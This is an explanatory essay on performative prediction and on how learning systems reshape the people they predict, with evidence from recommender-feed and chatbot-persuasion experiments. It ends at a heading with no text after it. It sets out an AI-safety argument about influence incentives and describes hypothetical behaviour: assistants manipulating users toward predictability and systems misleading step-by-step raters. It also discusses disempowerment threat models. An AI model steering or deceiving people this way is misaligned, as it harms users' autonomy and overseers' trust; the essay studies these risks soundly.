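# From the side effects of today's learning systems to planners that reshape their environment

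## How a learning system changes the data it learns from

Machine learning systems find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or choose actions. Textbook theory assumes that using a system does not affect the data it learns from. This is close to true for weather forecasts, but less so for predictions about people, who read them, act on them, or live with decisions that others base on them. The next batch of data then records what those people did, so the system learns from behavior it has influenced.

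Economists have discussed this problem since the 1920s, and computer scientists have had a formal theory of it since 2020. It is now also debated in AI safety, where some researchers see the mostly weak side effects of today's systems as an early sign that a system that plans far ahead and predicts people well might have a strong incentive to change those people. The concepts behind that argument mostly come from ordinary software.

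### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a crowd driving home from a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and a navigation app predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster. Many drivers follow the advice, and the small road jams. The forecast fitted the traffic when the app made it, but became false because drivers acted on it.

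A news feed can instead help make its predictions come true by acting on them. If its software predicts that a reader will like a certain kind of story and puts one at the top, the reader is more likely to click on it. Seeing the story may also increase the reader's later interest. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point to the illusory truth effect, in which people who have already seen a fake news story tend to judge it more accurate.

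The self-negating traffic forecast and the self-fulfilling news feed are both examples of performative effects, which are changes in the world, especially in people, that result from deploying a predictive or learning system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses a more serious example, hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the records show a correct prediction.

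In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a reply made in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, by Herbert Simon. Suppose a pollster publishes a candidate's expected vote share and voters react to it. The result must be at least 0% if the forecast is 0%, and at most 100% if the forecast is 100%. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast in that range must equal the result it produces. So a public prediction can, in principle, be correct. The argument doesn't show how to find that forecast, or whether publishing it makes the public better off.

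### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning models make a separate prediction for each person or case, which calls for a more general theory. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied one. They write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using model θ. A loss function measures how far each prediction misses, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from D. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest risk on one fixed D. The quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk:

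PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model is now both the thing being tested and the cause of the test data, so "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each candidate on the data that its own deployment would produce.

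Suppose a forecaster announces a number θ, people react, and the average outcome becomes 1 + 0.5θ. An announcement of 0 produces an average of 1. The forecaster retrains on the new data and announces 1, which moves the average to 1.5. The next announcements are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, each covering half of the remaining distance to 2. The process settles at 2 because announcing 2 produces an average of 2. If people reacted against the forecast, as drivers do, and the average were 1 − 0.5θ, the announcements would alternate between too low and too high (0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625) as they approached two-thirds. Retraining does not always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when people's response is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss.

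At the stable point, the forecast causes half of the outcome. No one could detect this from the data, because the forecast matches the average outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers.

In this example the stable forecast is also the optimal one, provided that the forecaster measures loss by squared error and the scatter around the average never changes. A forecast of 2 matches the average exactly, and no forecast can reduce the scatter. The stable and optimal forecasts differ once a forecast can make the world more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. Without any influence it would land heads with probability ½ + μ, but a forecast of ½ + θ changes the probability to ½ + μ + εθ. (Their version has a second kind of coin, biased towards tails, which behaves as the mirror image.) The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and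 the optimal forecast has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast doesn't influence it. The stable forecast is about 64.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. This forecast is off by 7.5 percentage points but still has a lower average squared error than the stable one, 0.225 against roughly 0.230. The exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

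Plain retraining would never arrive at that 75%, because it fits whatever data the last model produced, which leads to the stable forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that stability is easy to check because it takes data from only one deployment, while optimality is not, because checking it requires knowing how every other model would have done on the data that it would have caused. Finding the exaggerated forecast requires experimenting with the coin's response or predicting it in advance.

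### Learning and steering

There are thus two ways to predict better. A system can fit the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or it can move the world to where prediction is easier or more rewarding, which they call steering. They separate the two with a short identity. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its replacement. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

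The first term is the new model's loss on the world that the old model left behind. The bracket is the further change in loss after the world reacts to the new model. Suppose the coin forecaster switches from the stable 64.3% to the optimal 75%. The first term rises from about 0.230 to 0.241, because 75% describes the current coin poorly. The bracket is about −0.016, which more than offsets that rise, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

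On a shopping or video platform, learning means discovering what customers already prefer, and steering means pushing their consumption towards whatever suits the platform. How far the operator can push people on average, called its performative power, has to be measured. The identity also doesn't depend on intentions. A negative bracket means that the new model gains from the change in people, but that gain can be an accident that no training process was optimizing for. Evidence for the size of an effect, for a gain from it, or for the pursuit of that gain is often weak evidence for the other two.

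The same split applies to chat assistants. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) uses invented numbers to compare two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the stronger model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. The stronger model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and a user who receives an excellent draft returns with a difficult request. Over two rounds, the stronger model ends with a success rate of about 81%, against nearly 87% for the weaker one, because it receives more difficult requests. Li therefore divides a measured difference between two models into the difference on the same prompts and the effect of the change in prompts. A model's score can also rise because it steers users towards easier requests, even if it does not improve on any of them.

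### Who uses the system, and what they want

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a learning system's outputs cause in its own future inputs. The term is narrower than "performative effect", which also covers effects on people that never reach the system's later inputs. When a bank's risk score leads to a high interest rate and the borrower defaults, that is a performative effect. It becomes auto-induced shift when the default enters the data for the next version of the score. Much distributional shift has causes unrelated to the system. For example, a crash-prediction model trained on summer data will do badly on snowy roads regardless of its earlier predictions.

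The shift takes two forms. One is a change in who uses the system, which statisticians call covariate shift. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The recommendation software may then score better without learning anything new about any reader.

Something similar could happen to language models. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the model Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The researchers then trained identical copies of smaller models, one on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90% Republican. Across three model families, the paired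 copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The 90/10 split is deliberately unrealistic, as a stress test. The full loop, in which users sort themselves, models drift and users sort themselves further, exists so far only in the researchers' simulation.

The other form, concept shift, is a change in what the same users want or believe. The illusory truth effect is an example, because the same reader comes to respond differently to the same kind of story. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect a similar feedback loop between language models and the public, in which models learn people's beliefs, strengthen them by repeating them with an air of authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. In records of real conversations, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users'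 messages after the release of new GPT versions, though in some cases diversity rose instead. The drops fit the hypothesis, but their timing is only suggestive, because a new release can also change what people use a chatbot for.

Auto-induced shift can be what the designers wanted. Krueger and colleagues mention an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that flags patients who are likely to be readmitted soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up and keep them well. Anyone who checked such a model only against later records might conclude that it had become less accurate, because the patients it had helped would look like false alarms. Krueger and colleagues distinguish these cases from the inflammatory news outlet by whether the change serves the system's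 purpose. A collision alarm is meant to reduce crashes, but the outlet's software was meant to predict what existing readers like, not to change the readership.

### Reward, horizon and planning

Whether a system gains from changing people depends a good deal on which consequences count in its training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It takes actions and receives a reward, a number that rates the results, and training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. For a news feed, the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Loss plays the same role in prediction, except that lower is better.

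A system's planning horizon is the number of future steps that count when it chooses its actions or is trained to choose them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as maximizing the expected sum of present and future rewards. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its value.

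The planning horizon differs from two similarly named quantities defined in *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions it requires, and an agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a given success rate. For example, a feed can make millions of recommendations in a row while its software optimizes each one only for the next click.

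A system of that kind is a myopic learner, meaning that it trains only on the immediate result of each output (equivalent to setting γ to 0). Suppose one story has a 60% chance of a click and leaves the reader's tastes unchanged, so each later story also has a 60% chance. Another has a 50% chance but shapes the reader's tastes so that each later story has a 70% chance. A myopic learner favours the first. Over ten visits, without discounting, the second brings 6.8 expected clicks and the first brings 6, so a learner that optimised for all ten visits would favour the second. Krueger and colleagues argue that myopic learners have no incentive to cause distributional shift, because shift can improve only future performance. They also show that an incentive can be hidden from a learner rather than absent, and that changing the training method can reveal it.

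Myopia is only a partial safeguard. Any recommender has some influence on its users' preferences, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out, and a myopic one has less. Myopic training also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next word fragment. And if a person rates each step, a system can get a higher rating immediately by misleading that person about the step, without planning ahead.

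A capable planner, at the opposite extreme from the myopic learner, predicts the long-run results of its actions, including their effect on people, and chooses among them accordingly. The nearest established term is "long-term planning agents", used in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). A capable planner needs both a long horizon and a good model of people. A system may count rewards years ahead but be unable to predict how people will react, or it may predict people well but value only their next response. Today's language-model agents have some of the abilities of a capable planner. The length of task they can finish has grown roughly exponentially, but Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of earlier decisions or drift from their goal during long jobs. If a capable planner replaced the coin forecaster and were rewarded only for accuracy,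 it would work out how the coin responds and announce 75%.

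## The argument from weak effects now to strong incentives later

A forecaster that exaggerates a coin's bias does no harm. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable system could do something similar to people, and they treat the small effects of today's software as evidence for that worry. They rarely write the argument out in full. Pieced together from several authors, it has six premises:

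1. Today's learning systems change people and the data that people produce.
2. Where such a change would raise a system's score, an influence incentive exists, even if the system doesn't act on it.
3. Longer planning horizons and greater influence over people enlarge the incentive and make it easier for training to find.
4. Systems that developers train hard on a score will tend to act on the incentive.
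5. Correction by developers, users and regulators will not reliably keep pace.
6. In a capable planner, the result is environment-reshaping on a dangerous scale, meaning lasting changes to people, institutions or surroundings that the system makes because they serve its objective.

The conclusion is that today's weak effects are early signs of a danger that grows with capability, so developers should deal with it before they build capable planners.

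An influence incentive is a gain in score that a system could get by changing people or the environment. It isn't a desire, and it can exist even if nothing in training leads the system towards it. Krueger and colleagues compare it to the incentive to fit a model to the data set aside for testing it. Doing so would raise any model's test score, but developers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. An incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would learn to do so given enough of both. It is pursued if the learner does act on it. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the task is too hard for it or because it has easier ways to raise its score.

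The earlier example of a news feed that shapes its reader's tastes shows how the incentive in premise 3 grows. If the shaping costs c expected clicks now and adds δ to the chance of a click on each later visit, then over n visits the feed gains

δ(n − 1) − c

The gain from shaping a reader's tastes depends on the horizon multiplied by the strength of the influence, so even a weak influence increases total clicks over a long enough horizon. With c = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, shaping tastes loses clicks over ten visits, but over 1,000 visits it adds about 0.9 clicks to an expected 600. Detecting so small a gain in training would require data from thousands of readers, because one reader's total typically varies by about 15 clicks by chance. A stronger influence would produce a larger gain that is easier to detect.

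A longer horizon does not always favor influence, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes cases in which influencing people becomes the best policy as the horizon grows, then stops being the best as it grows further. If δ were 0.1, but the reader tired of the feed after twenty visits and then clicked only 40% of the time instead of the usual 60%, shaping tastes would increase total clicks over ten visits but reduce them over thirty.

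Premise 4 requires the score to affect the system's behavior somehow, and planning is only one way this can happen. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out that developers create pressure to steer the world if they choose among versions of a model by how well each one predicts after deployment. For example, a company might try forecasts of 64.3%, 70% and 75% on three copies of the coin from the previous section and keep the most accurate. The average squared errors are about 0.230, 0.226 and 0.225, so the company would keep the 75% forecast, even though nobody there meant to influence the coin and none of the three versions planned anything.

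### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users more extreme. Russell says that social media algorithms had already learned to do this, lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

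This is sound as an account of an incentive, because a system that can make users more extreme gains by doing so if extreme users are easier to predict. But it is also a historical claim that users did become more extreme, that platforms scored better as a result, and that their software had learned to cause the change. A myopic algorithm would have had no incentive to learn this. Russell is more careful in his later essay *If We Succeed* (2022), where he treats it as a possibility that a machine will gradually mold people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way culture and propaganda lead people to comply with those in power.

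Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed in which recommendations inevitably changed the audience, and found that only the more accurate learners exploited this. In their discussion of related work, they write that emergent incentives to influence the world are central to many concerns about advanced AI, and they cite Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who wrote early and influential accounts of those concerns. They don't estimate how likely an advanced system is to behave like their toy learners.

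Nora Ammann (2023), in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, makes the extrapolation explicit. She starts from the idea that an operator with a lot of performative power can in effect choose which future to bring about and then predict that one. She extends this to personal AI assistants, which have to guess what people want because people can't spell out everything. An assistant will guess better if those wants become simpler. In her example, a person used to try a new dish now and then, but the assistant narrows their tastes until they always ask for burger and fries. The assistant's guesses become more accurate and the person gets what they ask for, but they have lost something that accuracy doesn't measure. Ammann stresses that this requires no malice. She also sees little reason to expect human psychology to resist a superintelligent persuader.

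The burger example depends on how the assistant is scored. If it scores higher when a user keeps exploring restaurants, it has an incentive to encourage exploration instead. The researcher Micah Carroll objected that systems need not gain from predictability. Ammann accepted part of this, replying that the pressure comes partly from the commercial setting in which firms use the systems.

### Three ways to read today's evidence

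The same evidence about recommenders and chatbots can support three different inferences, and critics of one often leave the others untouched.

On the trend reading, systems influence people a little now, more capable systems will influence them more, and at some point the influence will become dangerous. Good evidence for this would be measurements, made in the same way on successive generations of systems, that rise with capability or planning horizon. Flat or falling measurements would count against it. A single study is weaker evidence of a trend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that AI models built to seek a relationship with the user can change people's view of AI from tool to friend and increase their demand for AI companionship. That supports premise 1, but doesn't show whether influence grows as systems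 become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes, which fits a trend. But according to the report, it is unclear whether present misbehavior foreshadows the kind that could lead to a loss of control.

The common-structure reading, which doesn't depend on a curve, holds that weak and strong systems share an arrangement in which a system's outputs change people, people's reactions affect its score, and some reactions score better than others. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) finds this arrangement even in a system that only answers questions. If several answers would each come true once announced, a system scored on accuracy can lower its loss by choosing the one whose outcome is easiest to predict. Suppose that announcing a 40% risk that a bank will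 fail leaves the risk at 40%, while announcing 95% starts a run that raises the risk to 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected squared errors are 0.24 and about 0.05. The system therefore scores better by announcing the forecast that causes the run, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

Researchers could test this reading by changing the arrangement. It gains support if very different systems begin to steer people once they have long horizons, feedback from people and a good model of them, and stop when one of these is removed. Systems that have all three and still don't steer people would count against it. The reading would also matter less if future systems lacked the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor, called Scientist AI, whose training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed answers. It could predict the run on the bank, but its training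 would not favor answers that cause one. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, also argues from structure, but for the opposite side. He calls misalignment the default outcome of machine learning and infers from the features of current cases that the risk grows with capability.

On the existence-proof reading, the most modest one, a single clear case shows that the mechanism is possible, even if it comes from a toy environment. Critics can undercut this claim by showing that the result came from a flaw in the experiment, but further evidence of mild effects in the real world doesn't weaken it. The claim also doesn't support a forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about research on badly specified objectives and distributional shift, which can establish particular failure modes but not, by itself, a probability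 of extinction. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own proofs, which show that some proxies (scores that stand in for what developers really want) lead to catastrophe. Estimating how likely such proxies are would require knowing which ones training tends to produce. A bias towards simple functions is a natural assumption, but the estimate then depends heavily on the formal language used to measure simplicity.

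A small effect today weakens the trend reading most, because that reading takes its starting point and slope from measured effects. The common-structure reading predicts small effects from systems that look one step ahead and have little influence over each user. In the news-feed formula, a δ of 0.001 would be very hard to measure, but the incentive would still appear at a long enough horizon. The size of the effects in short-sighted systems is therefore weak evidence either way about the common structure, since even large effects may be accidents. Anyone who relies on this reading should state in advance what horizon, influence and training ought to produce steering. Otherwise they can explain away every negative result by calling the system too weak.

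### Where the replies attack

Critics who call the effects mild are disputing premises 1 and 3. They have long had room to doubt premise 1. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The dispute over premise 3 is about whether effects and incentives grow together. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that people and institutions may adapt only slightly to a weak system but more sharply to a capable one. In their account, however, this adaptation spoils the patterns that the system was exploiting, which gives reason to expect larger effects but also to doubt that the system will gain from them.

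Planning horizons may well lengthen for benign reasons. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current training for rewarding immediate satisfaction and calls for objectives that cover a user's long-term well-being. It also describes how recommender platforms tried to look further ahead by moving from clicks to "long-term value", which they measured mostly by whether users stayed and kept engaging. A system with that objective has an incentive to make users dependent on it that a myopic system lacks.

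The reply that the effects are correctable targets premise 5, and it could defeat the conclusion even if premises 1 to 4 are true. Developers can retrain a system that manipulates people, and users can stop using it. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI developers can change a system within days, while skills, laws and social norms take weeks to years to adjust, and that a society that has settled into a bad arrangement may find it hard or impossible to leave. Speed also helps with correction, because a company can withdraw a harmful model as quickly as it released it, but withdrawing the model doesn't undo the habits people formed while using it. Dung also expects more capable systems to be harder to align, which would make corrections less reliable.

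Other critics reject premises 4 and 6. They accept that systems influence people and may benefit from it, but deny that this resembles a takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a related step in arguments about AI catastrophe, the inference from misalignment to the disempowerment of humanity. People usually call a system misaligned if its goals or behavior are unintended or undesirable. The inference requires a much stronger kind of misalignment, in which the system gives far too little weight to how bad it would be to disempower people. An assistant that narrows someone's diet is misaligned only in the usual sense.

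This objection is strong against anyone who treats a manipulative news feed as a small version of an AI that seizes power. It is weaker against premise 6 as stated, which requires dangerous reshaping but no attempt to take control. If AI assistants made a billion people slightly more dependent and easier to predict, the total change could be dangerous even if no assistant sought power.

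## How much today's systems change people

Today's systems affect clicks, policy opinions and party loyalties to different degrees, because some of these are much easier to change than others. Several large experiments support critics who call the effects mild. For example, three months without the usual ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram caused no detectable change in users' political attitudes. But moving a search result down by one place reduces its clicks by almost half, and one conversation with a chatbot can shift opinion on a policy by more than ten points out of 100. Comparing these effects requires a definition of influence that works for any outcome.

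### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed such a definition for use in competition law. An operator's performative power is the largest average change in participants that it could cause by deploying a different algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of algorithms that the operator could deploy, and N is the number of participants. For each participant u, z(u) is the outcome under the current algorithm and z_f(u) is what it would be under algorithm f. dist measures how far apart these two outcomes are, and E is the average over random variation.

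Suppose a video platform has four viewers and could switch to either of two new algorithms. The first would make every viewer watch one more minute of political videos a day. The second would leave two viewers as they are, make the third watch two minutes less and the fourth ten minutes more. Decreases count as much as increases because dist measures only the size of a change, so the average change is one minute under the first algorithm and three under the second. The platform's performative power over political viewing is the larger of these averages, three minutes.

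An investigator has to choose which outcome to measure, because the same platform can have great power over what people click and little over how they vote. The investigator doesn't need to know what the operator wants or whether the operator achieves it, and doesn't need to try every algorithm in F. Any single change gives a lower bound, since the largest possible effect must be at least as large as the one observed.

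Hardt and colleagues also studied what raises and lowers this power in a simple market model. The power falls when people have good alternatives to a service, and competition between two identical services can reduce it to zero. It is greatest when a monopolist can treat each person differently. The model assumes that people adapt to an algorithm deliberately, as video makers do when they try to rank higher, and that they spend no more effort on this than the service is worth to them. People whose opinions drift without their noticing don't weigh effort against benefit in this way, so competition may protect them less.

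### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The case depended partly on how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this in *An engine not a camera* (2024) without access to Google's software. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could reorder or hide parts of a results page before it appeared. For each new search, the extension randomly showed either the normal page or one of several altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the ads or shopping boxes.

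Over five months the researchers collected 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 for analysis, nearly all of them from Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when the extension showed it second, a loss of about 44%. In third place it lost more than half of its clicks. It lost the most, 66%, when it dropped one place and appeared with ads and shopping boxes. That figure applies only to searches for which Google shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

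Because the extension made only small changes, these losses are lower bounds on what Google could do. The researchers approached the participants personally, so the sample doesn't represent search users in general, but the European Commission reported a similar loss in the UK for a drop of two places. The first result got the most clicks in every arrangement, which suggests that a ranking trained on clicks would tend to confirm its own order. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did there.

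The effect is large but brief. The researchers assumed that altering one page of results doesn't change how a person responds to the next, and they kept the alterations small to make that plausible. Their design therefore measures where people click and can't detect lasting changes in what people want or believe.

### Turning a feed on and off

Social media experiments have looked for more lasting changes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' ranking algorithms to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends.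 Yet over three months the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarization or affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one).

That experiment tested the effect of turning a platform's algorithm off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the effect of turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers asked active US users which feed they already used, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

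Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Party identification and affective polarization did not change. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the group was small. For the Trump question, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

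Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 people. Their answers to the Trump question differed by only one point, which could easily be chance. The true change could still be as large as about four points, so that question alone is not enough to show that turning the algorithm on and turning it off have different effects. The difference is much clearer in an index of all the questions on policy and current news, which moved by 0.12 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on and hardly at all when it was turned off.

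The likely reason is that people kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them. Political activists wrote about 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21% of those in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11% and 27%, respectively. Conservative posts were also somewhat more common in the algorithmic feed. After seven weeks, 11.7% of people who had switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, against 8.0% of those who had not. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so turning the algorithm off would not remove posts from accounts the user started following while it was on. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they would have otherwise.

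This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the participants had used the algorithms before the experiment began. An experiment that turns an algorithm off can miss changes that the algorithm has already caused. The explanation is not certain, because X differs from Meta's platforms, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from people who don't. The contrast on X remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits.

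Even feeds that researchers designed to change people have had small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US election. Four were meant to reduce polarization, for example by promoting posts that appeal to both parties, and the fifth added reliable news. Together they lowered an index of affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. That is a small change for six months of altered feeds, though the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

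The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to it and users would influence each other. The experiment could not capture either effect because it changed the feeds of scattered individuals. It also did not change their feeds on phones, because the extension worked only on desktop computers.

### Persuasion by chatbots

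The effects are larger when a system is trying to persuade someone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Across the versions the researchers tested, the persuasive conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept 36% to 42% of the initial shift.

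People's choice of candidate is harder to influence. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot moved their preference by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. Political advertising, by comparison, probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The results on X are similar, with some change in views on particular issues and none in party identification.

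A longer follow-up found that most of the effect disappears. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had time to prepare and received cash bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

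The AI models' advantage came mostly from the amount of information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

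Changes in people's opinions are also a poor guide to changes in what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models asked participants to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the petition, while they mostly increased signing among people who already did. The small changes in attitudes in the feed experiments therefore don't rule out larger changes in behavior.

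Such changes in behavior may be brief as well. In the comparison with human persuaders, an AI model increased how much people donated to charity from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either.

These experiments may overstate the influence of chatbots in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to take part. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment people can ignore a chatbot, and that many other messages compete for their attention. The experiments could also understate it. They mostly measured the effect of one short conversation on a topic, whereas many people return to the same assistant every day. Daily contact might renew the effect before it fades, or people might stop responding to it.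 A follow-up after one conversation can't show which happens.

### From deployed systems to optimized ones

The feed experiments support the reply that today's systems change people only mildly. They make it unlikely that the ranking algorithms on Facebook, Instagram or X were rapidly transforming the average participant's general political outlook. Anyone who claims such an effect has to explain why experiments with thousands of people didn't find it.

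These results are much weaker evidence about what the same platforms could do. In the definition of performative power, a deployed algorithm is only one member of F, and platforms normally choose it to keep people engaged, not to change their opinions. Another algorithm in F might have a far larger effect. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested don't rule this out. Researchers chose them because they seemed promising and practical, and nobody trained them on how much each user's polarization fell. Their small effect shows that five reasonable ideas achieved little, but an optimizer could test many more.

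The 2025 chatbot experiments show that optimizing a chatbot for persuasion can increase its effect on people's opinions. In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version. Among people who disagreed at the start, the figures are 26.5 and 15.2.

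Optimization raised the average effect by about 70%, a substantial increase that still left most people some way from complete agreement. The method was also limited to picking replies one turn at a time within a single conversation. A system trained on how people's opinions change over months could find strategies that this method would miss, but nobody has shown that it would.

Larger models were also somewhat more persuasive. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 points. This is some evidence for the trend reading, on which influence grows with capability. Commercial models, which their developers fine-tune in different ways, showed no reliable trend, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. How a developer trains a model may therefore affect its persuasiveness more than its size does.

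### What averages hide
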